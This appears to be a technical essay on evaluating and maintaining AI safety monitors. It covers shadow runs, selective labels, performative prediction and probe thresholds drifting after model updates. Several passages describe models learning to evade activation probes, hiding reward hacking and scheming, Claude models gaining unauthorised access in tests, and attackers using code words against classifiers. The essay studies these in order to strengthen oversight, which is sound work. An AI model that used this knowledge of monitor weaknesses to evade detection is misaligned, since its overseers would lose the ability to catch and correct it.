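
Shadow data are very good at measuring how often a monitor fires. The table shows the 95% interval for a monitor that flags exactly 0.05% of the exchanges in the run, assuming that flags are independent:

| Exchanges | Flags | 95% interval for the flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.016% to 0.117% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.037% to 0.066% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.046% to 0.055% |
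| 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.049% to 0.051% |

If a monitor flags 500 of a million exchanges, the estimated flag rate has a margin of error of about 0.005 percentage points. The margin would be about three times as wide if those flags came from 50 users with ten flags each.

Large errors show up much sooner. An early prototype from Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate that a team would notice within the first hundred exchanges.

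Reviewers can also easily estimate the share of flags that are correct by reading a random sample of a few hundred, as in the earlier base-rate example.

Missed attacks are the hard part. Suppose that among 10 million exchanges, the monitor flags 70 of 100 harmful ones and misses 30. If reviewers label 10,000 random unflagged exchanges, they will find on average

10,000 × 30 / 10,000,000 = 0.03

missed attacks. There is a 97% chance that they find none. The result would then be consistent with anything up to about 3,000 missed attacks, so the true-positive rate could be as low as 2% or as high as 100%. For a 95% chance of finding even one of the 30, reviewers would have to read about 950,000 exchanges. At three minutes each, that is 47,500 hours of work.

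A team can improve on this by labelling the highest-scoring unflagged exchanges, because missed attacks often score just below the threshold. If 20 of the 30 missed attacks are among the top 100,000 unflagged exchanges, labelling 10,000 of those at random would find two on average, but would miss the ten that score lower. An automated reviewer, which OpenAI uses for its random 5% sample, makes much larger samples practical.

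The team can also send known attacks through the live system from test accounts and count how many the whole pipeline flags. This tests the software as well as the probe. The team has to mark these exchanges and leave them out of the flag rate, or they will contaminate the log as Wu's tests did. The result covers only attacks the team already knows about.

### Criteria for promotion

The people who decide whether a monitor is ready have usually spent months building it, which is a good reason to settle the criteria before anyone reads the log. For the pipeline from the previous section, with 10 million exchanges a day and about 166 final flags, a team might choose these invented limits:

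| Concern | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Too many blocks | No more than 200 final flags a day on average |
| Wrong flags | Reviewers judge at least a third of 300 random flags correct |
| Missed attacks | The pipeline flags at least 60% of the known attacks sent from test accounts |
| Missing or late scores | At least 99.9% of exchanges get a score, and 99% of scores arrive within 20 milliseconds |
| Unusual periods | The run lasts four full weeks without a change to the monitor |

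These come on top of the validation tests for topic, phrasing and user groups, which the monitor should already have passed.

The end date matters because a team that can stop whenever the results look good will eventually see good results. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 20% of days, independently, has a 21% chance of getting through a fixed week without one. If the team instead waits for any seven days in a row without a false alarm, it has an 84% chance of seeing them within 30 days.

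Since the log contains every score, the team can also work out how any other threshold would have performed, which is useful for revising a monitor. A threshold that looks best on one log will usually do slightly worse on the next, so the team can choose a new threshold using the first two weeks of data and test it on the last two.

After shadow mode, a monitor's response can vary with its confidence instead of blocking everything above a single threshold. *SECUREVENT* (Liang, 2026) proposes such a design for security monitoring in systems that pass messages between programs. The monitor starts in shadow mode, where operators compare its alerts with incident reports. Afterwards, low-confidence anomalies only produce alerts, medium-confidence ones lead to more logging or a new login, and high-confidence ones lead to restrictions. The plan is sensible, but Liang tested the detector only on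 synthetic data, so the paper doesn't show that the stages work.

### What a shadow run can't show

A shadow run doesn't block anyone, so its log can't show how people respond to being blocked. A developer whose security review is blocked might rephrase her question, appeal or move to another company's model. An attacker might try twenty new wordings. The operator also can't tell from a shadow run how many appeals to expect or how many staff it would need to handle them.

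A company can start to answer these questions with a canary release if it enforces on a share of accounts. If it enforced on a random 1% of messages instead, a blocked user could resend the message and have a 99% chance of getting an answer. Even with a canary release, the company can't identify every error, because nobody sees what a blocked answer would have been.

Shadow deployment can also fail to measure delay. Many teams score a copy of the traffic away from the serving path, so that a slow or broken monitor can't affect users. The log then records the monitor's decisions but not how long users would have waited for them. For a streaming monitor, it may record a flag at token 40 even though the score arrived only after the user had read 60 tokens. The team can measure the delay by running the probe on the serving path and ignoring its result, but then users experience the delay and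 are exposed to the risk of a crash.

Shadow deployment also doesn't test the blocking itself. During Anthropic's earlier bug bounty, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow run would have missed this error because the flags themselves were correct. Before taking a classifier out of shadow mode, a team should turn on enforcement for a test account, send a known attack and check that the answer stops.

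### Harm during the shadow run

The earlier objection to observing without enforcing also applies to a shadow run. If a pipeline would stop 66 attacks a day when enforcing, a four-week shadow run lets through about 1,850 attacks that it would have stopped.

A company that is replacing a working monitor can keep the old one active during the shadow run. The only preventable attacks that get through are then those that the new monitor would catch and the old one misses. If the old monitor already stops 50 of the 66 attacks a day that the new one would catch, about 450 preventable attacks get through in four weeks instead of 1,850. This approach doesn't help with a new risk that no existing safeguard covers.

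An active safeguard also affects the shadow data. If it stops 50 attacks a day before the model answers, a new monitor that reads answers can't flag them. The log might then show 16 correct flags and 100 false ones, so only 14% of the monitor's flags are correct. Working alone, the monitor would also have flagged the 50 blocked attacks, giving 66 correct flags and raising that share to 40%. The company should record the old safeguard's blocks next to the new monitor's scores, or it may reject a good monitor.

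Whether a shadow run is worth the delay depends on how uncertain the number of false alarms is. The pipeline in the previous section could wrongly block 100 exchanges a day or 2,000, depending on whether its two stages make the same mistakes. One day of live traffic is enough to show which. When missed attacks could be catastrophic, a company can run the monitor in shadow for a day or two, then block the highest-scoring exchanges and keep logging the rest. The four-week run is better suited to risks where another safeguard already stops most of the harm.

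Reviewers labeling the sample will sometimes read a request from a person who seems about to hurt somebody. The company needs to write a rule before the run starts for when a reviewer may step in. The log should record each intervention, because a flag has then had a consequence and that exchange is no longer part of a pure shadow run.

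## How enforcement changes the evidence

A team that starts blocking after a successful shadow run assumes that the monitor will keep making mistakes at the same rates. There is an argument that it won't:

1. Once a flag triggers a block, the score has consequences.
2. People respond to those consequences, and so does the model if the company trains on the flags.
3. These responses change how often a given score goes with real harm.
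4. The error rates from the shadow run therefore no longer hold.

Step 1 is true of every enforcing monitor by definition, but the consequences can be too small to matter. In a layered system like OpenAI's, if the probe flags a harmless exchange and the next reviewer clears it, the only consequence is some extra computing time. The user doesn't notice, so she has nothing to respond to. Steps 2 and 3 depend on who the users are and what the company does with its logs. But enforcement makes the evidence worse even if nobody responds, because once an exchange is blocked, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

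### Missing outcomes

When a monitor stops an answer, nobody sees the rest of it or what the user would have done with it. This is the selective-labels problem, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains with a bail example from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether he would have missed his court date or committed another crime. The court's records therefore contain these outcomes only for defendants whom judges released.

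*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z · Y*

For a monitor, Y* is 1 if the exchange would lead to harm if allowed, and 0 if not. Z is 1 if the operator allows the exchange and 0 if she blocks it. The recorded outcome Y is 0 for every blocked exchange, whether it was an attack or a student's homework question. An analyst who judged blocks only by the harm recorded afterward would therefore conclude that every block was a mistake.

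The severity of the problem depends on what the monitor targets. If it detects requests for malware, a reviewer can still judge a blocked request because it remains in the log. But if the monitor predicts that an agent will carry out an injected instruction, as in Gao's AgentDojo test, a successful block prevents the event that would have shown the prediction was right.

Many blocked exchanges are neither clearly attacks nor clearly harmless. Suppose a pipeline blocks 166 exchanges in a day. From the text before the block, reviewers judge 50 to be attacks and 60 to be harmless, and can't decide about the other 56. The share of correct blocks is then between 50/166 and 106/166, or 30% to 64%. Adding reviewers won't narrow this range if only the missing text could settle the undecided cases.

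Statisticians can recover the missing outcomes under two conditions. "Missing at random" means that, among cases that look the same in the records, the blocked and allowed ones would have had the same outcomes on average. "Strict overlap" means that every kind of case has at least some minimum chance of being allowed. Judges often violate the first condition because they see things in court that the records leave out. An automatic threshold satisfies it, since the recorded score alone decides, but violates strict overlap because cases above the threshold have no chance of being allowed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the records leave nothing out.

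*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists the usual workarounds for missing outcomes, including filling them in from observed cases and using a proxy. An operator could use exchanges just below the threshold to estimate how many of those just above it are harmless, but she can learn little from them about exchanges with much higher scores. Appeals are a possible proxy for wrongful blocks, but many wrongly blocked users never appeal, and some attackers also appeal.

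Unlike a court, an AI company can also give the blocked conversation to a copy of the model, let the copy finish the answer, and have a reviewer read it without sending it to the user. OpenAI does something similar to compare models, having them continue de-identified conversations from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses. An operator could use this method to resolve many of the 56 undecided cases. But a copy can't show what the user would have done with the answer, and a model may notice that simulated tools are fake and behave differently. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

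### Users who respond

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework measures a model's error on the cases that arise when people act on its predictions:

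PR(θ) = E_{x∼D(θ)} ℓ(x; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using the model, and the performative risk, PR(θ), is the average penalty on those cases. A shadow run measures errors on the traffic that arises when the new monitor blocks nothing. Once the monitor is enforcing, its errors depend on D(θ), which may differ from the shadow-run traffic.

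*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that using a model can change both the mix of cases and the relation between a case and its outcome. A change in the mix is easier to correct. The Gemini probe, for example, wrongly flags cybersecurity questions far more often than ordinary messages. If blocks drive away half of the people who ask such questions, the probe's overall false-positive rate falls even though it has not become more accurate on any topic. The company can detect this by tracking the false-positive rate and the number of messages for each topic.

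Attackers who try again can make the figures even more misleading. Suppose 100 attackers each send one request a day, and the monitor flags 70 of those requests along with 100 harmless messages. In a shadow run, every attacker gets an answer the first time and has no reason to retry. With enforcement, suppose each blocked attacker rewords the request and retries up to twice, and the monitor still catches 70% of attempts.

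| | One attempt each | Up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Attack messages sent | 100 | 219 |
| Attack messages blocked | 70 | 153 |
| Share of all blocks that are correct | 41% | 61% |
| Attackers who get an answer | 30 | 66 |

More than twice as many attackers succeed, even though the true-positive rate per message is unchanged and a larger share of blocks are correct. The company could see this problem by counting per attacker instead of per message, if it can tell which attempts come from the same attacker.

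This example assumes that attackers learn nothing from being blocked. If they learn which wordings get through, the relation between score and harm changes too, because a message with a low score becomes more likely to be an attack. Testers of Anthropic's earlier classifiers did find such wordings, including code words. Old labels can't correct for this change because they come from attacks written before anyone had a reason to use the new wordings.

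The usual response is to retrain the monitor on recent traffic, but acting on the new predictions can make them wrong. Suppose 10% of agent tasks of a certain kind end in damage when nobody intervenes. The operator restricts the agents more tightly when the monitor predicts a higher risk, and a prediction of r lowers the risk to 10% − r/2. The first monitor predicts 10%, and the damage rate falls to 5%. A monitor retrained on the new data predicts 5%, so the operator loosens the restrictions and the damage rate rises to 7.5%. After more rounds, both the prediction and the damage rate settle at about 6.7%.

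Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining there produces the same model. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the penalty has a suitable mathematical shape and the cases don't change too strongly in response to the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never reach one. If the restrictions in the example were twice as effective, lowering the risk to 10% − r, the predictions would alternate between 10% and 0% forever.

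A stable monitor also isn't necessarily good. In the original example, always predicting 20% would be inaccurate but would prevent all the damage. A 2023 review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning, where a model fits the world, from steering, where its predictions change the world. A stable model can be bad even when judged only by prediction error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable points converge on the model with the highest performative risk.

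The four-step argument resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as just a new name for this law. A self-fulfilling prediction, for example, becomes more accurate when people act on it.

Step 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. An operator has good reason to distrust a true-positive rate measured before attackers knew about the monitor. The false-positive rate for people with harmless requests, such as soup recipes, will probably stay accurate much longer, because these people are rarely blocked and have no reason to change how they write.

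### Training on flags

The company's own training can also adapt the model to the monitor. If the company penalises a model during training whenever a probe raises a flag, the model's weights change in whatever direction reduces flags. The model can get a better reward by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in a way the probe no longer detects, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two.

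OpenAI's evidence that penalties can lead to concealment comes from written reasoning, not activations. Penalising a model's written thoughts about cheating sometimes improved its behaviour in the short run but didn't stop most of the cheating. In experiments, models trained against activation probes could learn to evade a probe while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect, although some probes were harder to evade than others.

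Some signals may survive enforcement, because a model that needs a piece of information for a task can't erase it from its activations without doing the task worse. But the model may be able to store the information in a form the probe doesn't read. A probe that reads something the model doesn't use is easier to evade, because the model can change that part of its activations without hurting its performance.

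A monitor that only blocks answers puts no such pressure on the model. Training changes a model by computing a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight. A block during live use produces no gradient, so the next user gets exactly the same model. This is a strong argument against the claim that all enforcement weakens the signal, but it has two limits. A blocked agent can try another route within the same task, much as a user would. The argument also fails if the company later trains on its logs.

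Filtering can create pressure even without a penalty. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 stored transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a probe correctly flags 700 of them. If the company removes those, misbehaviour drops from 10% to 3.2% of the data. But the probe missed all 300 remaining examples, so any misbehaviour that the next model learns from them is likely to be hard for that probe to detect.

In October 2026, OpenAI described a policy of leaving a flagged sample's reward unchanged and keeping the sample in the training data. This policy avoids both kinds of pressure, but a model that cheats successfully may be rewarded for it even when the company's monitor catches the cheating.

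OpenAI's guidelines from September suggest a way to reduce that drawback. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend cleaning up the training tasks, adjusting the graders so that models lose reward for exploiting a test environment, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. A company that follows this advice penalises the cheating itself, such as opening a file of answers, and leaves the reasoning for a monitor to read. Keeping an activation probe's readings out of the grading could protect the probe in the same way.

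Observation can also distort the evidence, because a company may use flag counts to decide which model to release. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model, all of which misbehave in 2% of tasks, and its probe catches between 50% and 90% of this misbehaviour depending on the version. If the company releases the version with the fewest flags, it picks the one whose misbehaviour is hardest to detect. That version has a flag rate of 1%, compared with 1.8% for the easiest version to monitor, even though both misbehave equally often.

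This pressure is much weaker than a penalty during training. A choice among ten versions conveys at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information from the probe, while a penalty can adjust the weights at thousands of training steps. But the choices add up if a company keeps changing its model until the flags stop. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that when bad behaviour disappears in this way, the model may only have learned to conceal it better. In its November 2026 account of managing risk, OpenAI reports that it now tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. Such tests can reveal that a signal is weakening, provided they include misbehaviour the company has confirmed by other means.

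### Remedies and what they cost

Random review of unflagged traffic can reveal attacks that have moved below the threshold. It uses reviewers' time or computing power, exposes private conversations, and is likely to miss rare events unless the sample is large. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, and that traffic contained the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. At that rate, a problem must appear in 347 independent items before reviewers have a 50% chance of seeing at least one of them. The sample also doesn't help count wrongful blocks, because it contains only unflagged items.

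To count those, the operator can leave a small random share of flagged exchanges unblocked. This restores the overlap that a fixed threshold removes. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 low-severity exchanges a month, and the operator exempts 2% of them at random. Reviewers read the 200 exempted exchanges and judge 120 to be harmless. The estimated number of harmless exchanges among all the flags is

120 / 0.02 = 6,000

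with a 95% interval of about 5,300 to 6,700. The price is the other 80 exchanges, which were harmful and which the company knowingly let through. Exempting 0.5% instead would let through about 20, but the interval would be twice as wide.

No AI company appears to have published an example of such exemptions. They are hard to defend when a single missed attack could kill people, so the operator has to limit them to minor harms, and the resulting estimate applies only to those. The operator also has to keep them secret and, as in a canary release, assign them by account, so that attackers can't resend a blocked request until one gets through. Assigning them by account also lets the operator compare how exempt and blocked users behave afterwards, but it allows an attacker with an exempt account to get many answers.

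The company can also keep a second monitor only to observe. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has a separate monitor that looks for reward hacking in training data, and that the company says it does not train its models against this monitor. If the enforcing monitor's flag rate falls from 1% to 0.2% while the observing monitor's barely changes, the model or its users have probably learned to evade the enforcing one. If both rates fall, the flagged behavior may have become less common, or the same change may be hiding it from both monitors.

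Two probes on the same activations can easily fail together. Let w₁ be the weights of the enforcing probe and w₂ those of the observing probe. If training shifts the model's activations by −αw₁, the observing probe's score changes by −α(w₁ · w₂). If the two weight vectors have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the observing probe's score falls half as far as the enforcing probe's, even though nobody trained the model against it. An observing monitor that reads text or network logs is less vulnerable to this.

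The hardest part of keeping a monitor only for observation is not acting on its flags. Eventually it will flag something that the enforcing monitor missed, and the company will want to act. The company should act if somebody could get hurt, but each time it does, the observing monitor loses some of its independence. If the company keeps adjusting the model until the observing monitor stops raising flags, that monitor has become part of the training process, and the absence of flags is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

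## Keeping a threshold valid when the model changes

A new version of the monitored model can immediately change the monitor's error rates, even if people keep sending the same messages, whereas users and attackers may need weeks to adapt to a monitor.

Researchers fit a probe's weights to the activations of one version of a model. Further training changes the model, so the next version computes a different activation for the same text. If the activation moves by d, the score from an unchanged probe moves by w·d:

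w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

Only the part of the movement that lies along w affects the score. Activations can therefore move a long way perpendicular to w without changing the score, while a much smaller movement in the direction of w can push thousands of harmless messages over the threshold.

### Same ranking, different error rates

Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless messages. Attack scores have the same spread around a mean of 3, so the monitor catches 75% of attacks. The table shows what happens if a new version of the model adds the same amount to every score and the operator doesn't change the threshold.

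| Change in every score | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.98 |
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change how the messages rank, so the AUROC stays the same. An operator who checked only the AUROC would conclude that the update had no effect.

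The same shift increases the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by 2.5 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day, false flags would rise from 10,000 to about 48,000.

A probe's ranking of prompts often survives a model update. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four open base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. This supports reusing a probe, but it doesn't show that the old threshold still works, because AUROC measures only ranking.

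### A test on 16 public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to the threshold. They say that a monitor fails closed if an update at least doubles its false-positive rate, because it then flags harmless prompts that it used to pass. It fails open if the rate falls to half or less, because it is then more permissive than the operator intended. (Engineers also use these terms for whether a system blocks or allows traffic when a component crashes.)

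For each update, Shire and Kim trained five linear probes on the old version of the model, using harmful and harmless prompts from a safety dataset. They set each probe's threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the new version. They repeated the random split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times. They tested two of the 16 updates on two datasets each, which makes 18 test cells.

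In the first phase, the threshold failed closed in eight of nine cells. In the second, it failed closed in two, failed open in one and stayed within the limits in six. The table shows some results at the 1% threshold.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Attacks flagged | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.38 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 | Failed closed |
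| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.78 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 | Failed closed |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.22 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 | Failed closed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.58 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 | Within limits |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned stage | 5.87 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 | Failed closed |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned stage | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 | Within limits |
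| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 | Failed open |

A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. The false-positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B changed from base to instruct, going from 1.01% to 15.12%. (That is a ratio of about 15, but the table gives 17.38 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the 1,000 splits.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell had a larger AUROC change in either direction.

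Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, as it does in the lower rows of the invented example. These monitors would have caught more attacks, but they would also have wrongly blocked many more users.

The monitor for Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite problem. After the update from v0.1 to v0.2, it caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of the old one. This closely matches the first row of the invented example, where every score drops by one standard deviation. An operator would probably hear about a monitor that fails closed, because blocked users complain, but when a monitor fails open, complaints go down and the update looks like an improvement. One such result isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

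A small change in the overall false-positive rate can also hide a large change for some users. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate was only 1.17 times the old one. But on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words, the monitor flagged 2.18 times as many safe prompts as before. People who ask harmless questions about security or medicine would notice the update much more than other users.

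#### Why the two phases can't be compared

Several things changed together between the two phases, so Shire and Kim warn against reading 8 of 9 against 3 of 9 as evidence that turning a base model into an instruct model does more damage than later updates. In the first phase, all updates started from a base model, and the probes averaged the activations of all the tokens in the bare prompt. In the second phase, instruct models received prompts in their chat format, and the probes averaged only the activations of the tokens in the user's message. The second phase also used calibration sets five times as large, and Shire and Kim chose its updates by a rule fixed in advance, which they hadn't done in the first phase.

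The way a probe reads the prompt can matter. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt, no update failed closed and three failed open. The rerun also used newly selected layers, so the different result may not come from the choice of token alone. In three of the nine second-phase updates, the text that reached the model also changed, for example because the new version added a default system prompt.

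#### Short fine-tunes

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the kind of update matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate was off its target by a typical factor of about 1.6 across layers when the model was trained on general instructions, and about 10 when it was trained on a safety dataset.

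The error was largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400, so a fine-tune isn't safe just because it is short. These results come from one training run per dataset. If they hold more widely, a quick safety patch after an incident is reason to check the monitor again.

### Finding the damage without new labels

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts that set the threshold can run them through the new version and compare the scores. Shire and Kim propose this estimate of how much the false-positive rate has changed:

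G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores on the old version, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same statistics for the new version. Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. They average G over the five probes and raise an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose T is 2.33, the old scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The numerator is then Q(1.52), or 6.4%, and the denominator is 1%, so G is 6.4. With only the change in mean, G would be 3.4. In the second phase, the changes in mean and spread together accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons, and the change in mean alone did so in 46.

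Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if its monitor failed open or closed.

| Check | What it compares | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | How well the probe ranks stored labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Any difference between old and new scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
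| Estimated rate, G | Estimated share of harmless prompts above the threshold | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Actual share of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The general drift test finds slightly more of the damage but raises an alarm on nearly half of the undamaged cases, because scores can change in ways that don't affect the threshold. An operator using it would have to investigate almost every update.

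Counting the stored prompts that score above the threshold works about as well as the formula. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% threshold, only about ten score above it before the update, so chance has a large effect on the count. The formula uses every score, and with only 200 prompts it separated damaged from undamaged cases better than counting did.

The percentages in the table are less certain than they look, because many of the 156 cases share a model, and Shire and Kim chose the limits of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores. On their fine-tuned models, the check also flagged 95.9% of damaged cases and cleared 98.8% of the others.

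Comparing the two models' activations directly is a poor way to check whether a threshold is still valid. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity of at least 0.993 at every layer, on a standard measure where 1 means essentially identical, but the monitor's false-positive rate more than tripled when the model changed.

### Re-setting the threshold

To repair the false-positive rate, the operator then uses the stored prompts' new scores to pick a threshold that flags 1% of those prompts, without changing the probe. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

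A single re-set is much less precise than that average. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone leaves the true rate anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the sample size:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target rate and r is the acceptable relative error. To come within a quarter of the target in either direction (r = 0.25), the operator needs about 6,400 harmless prompts for a 1% target and about 64,000 for a 0.1% target. If she needs to be highly confident of staying within a budget, she can apply the order-statistic rule from the section on alarm thresholds to the new scores.

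Berlin, who works at Cisco, recalibrates the whole range of scores at every release, so that a published score of 0.5 always stands for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 for 0.01%. This helps when one probe has several thresholds, such as one for review and a higher one for blocking, because the software that uses them doesn't have to change. In a test on credit-card fraud, the false-positive rates on new data were within 2.3% of their targets for targets down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%.

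#### What the stored prompts must be like

As in the first calibration, the stored prompts must be harmless, because attacks among them raise the threshold. Shire and Kim also show that someone who can tamper with an update or the stored prompts can make a monitor miss attacks, so the company has to control who can change either.

The prompts must also resemble current traffic, because the false-positive rate varies with the mix of topics. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold on harmless text from a different population did not achieve the target false-positive rate.

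Choosing the threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before works only while the share of attacks stays constant. If attacks increase, this method raises the threshold to keep the number of flags steady, so the monitor catches a smaller share of them. When Shire and Kim raised the share of attacks from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate dropped to less than a third of its target, and the monitor caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts.

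The operator needs the text of the stored prompts, because the old scores alone can't show how the new version responds to them. A company that deletes all its transcripts after 30 days therefore needs a permanent reference set of public prompts, synthetic prompts, or conversations whose users have agreed to let the company keep them. Public prompts are easier to keep but less likely to resemble the company's traffic.

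#### What a new threshold can't repair

Re-setting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but does not always restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral-7B update, the unchanged threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts, but only because it also flagged 15% of harmless ones. With the new threshold, the monitor caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update. Detection also fell for the same update on the second dataset, but it stayed close to its old level or rose in the other first-phase cases.

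If the probe no longer ranks attacks above harmless messages, no threshold will help. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports an extreme case, though with new inputs rather than a new model. Probes for models that read images and text had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67 on unfamiliar benchmarks. New thresholds brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the probes then caught 6% to 14% of hazards, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the new benchmarks. An operator who resets a threshold should therefore also run stored, labelled attacks through the monitor.

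### Realigning the activations

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) judges monitors mainly by AUROC. Duan trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and prompts a model should refuse, then kept the probes frozen through twelve kinds of model update. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure.

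Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a big drop in only 1.9% of 840 cases and no operational failures. Fine-tuning with LoRA and related methods caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one in seven ended in operational failure. Across all updates, probes for personal data had a big drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect prompts the model should refuse.

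When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still there, but the old probe was reading it in the wrong direction. Duan's repair is to run unlabelled prompts through both versions and fit a map A that turns the new activations back into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then reads the result:

s = w·(A h_new) + b

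Of 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70, which is a low bar for a monitor that blocks people.

Shire and Kim tried realignment with two kinds of map, fitted on the stored harmless prompts. The AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 test units with one map and in 13 of 27 with the other. This isn't quite a fair test of Duan's method, because none of their probes was stale by Duan's criteria, so there was little for realignment to repair. But it shows that an operator who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate, and probably has to reset the threshold as well.

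Duan also measured the share of targets caught at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. For harmful requests, the median loss was 10 percentage points, even though the median AUROC fell by only 0.024. A new threshold can't recover those detections, but realignment or retraining might.

Both papers find that the monitored information usually survives an update but that the old probe can misread it without any visible sign, and both recommend retesting a monitor after the model's weights change. The median fall in AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.037 under LoRA for Duan and about 0.009 for Shire and Kim, who used other models, data and tasks and can't explain the gap. Duan found that quantisation barely changed the AUROC, but whether thresholds stay valid remains an open question, because the AUROC also barely moved in Shire and Kim's failures. Duan recommends spot checks after quantisation,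 and these should include the false-positive rate.

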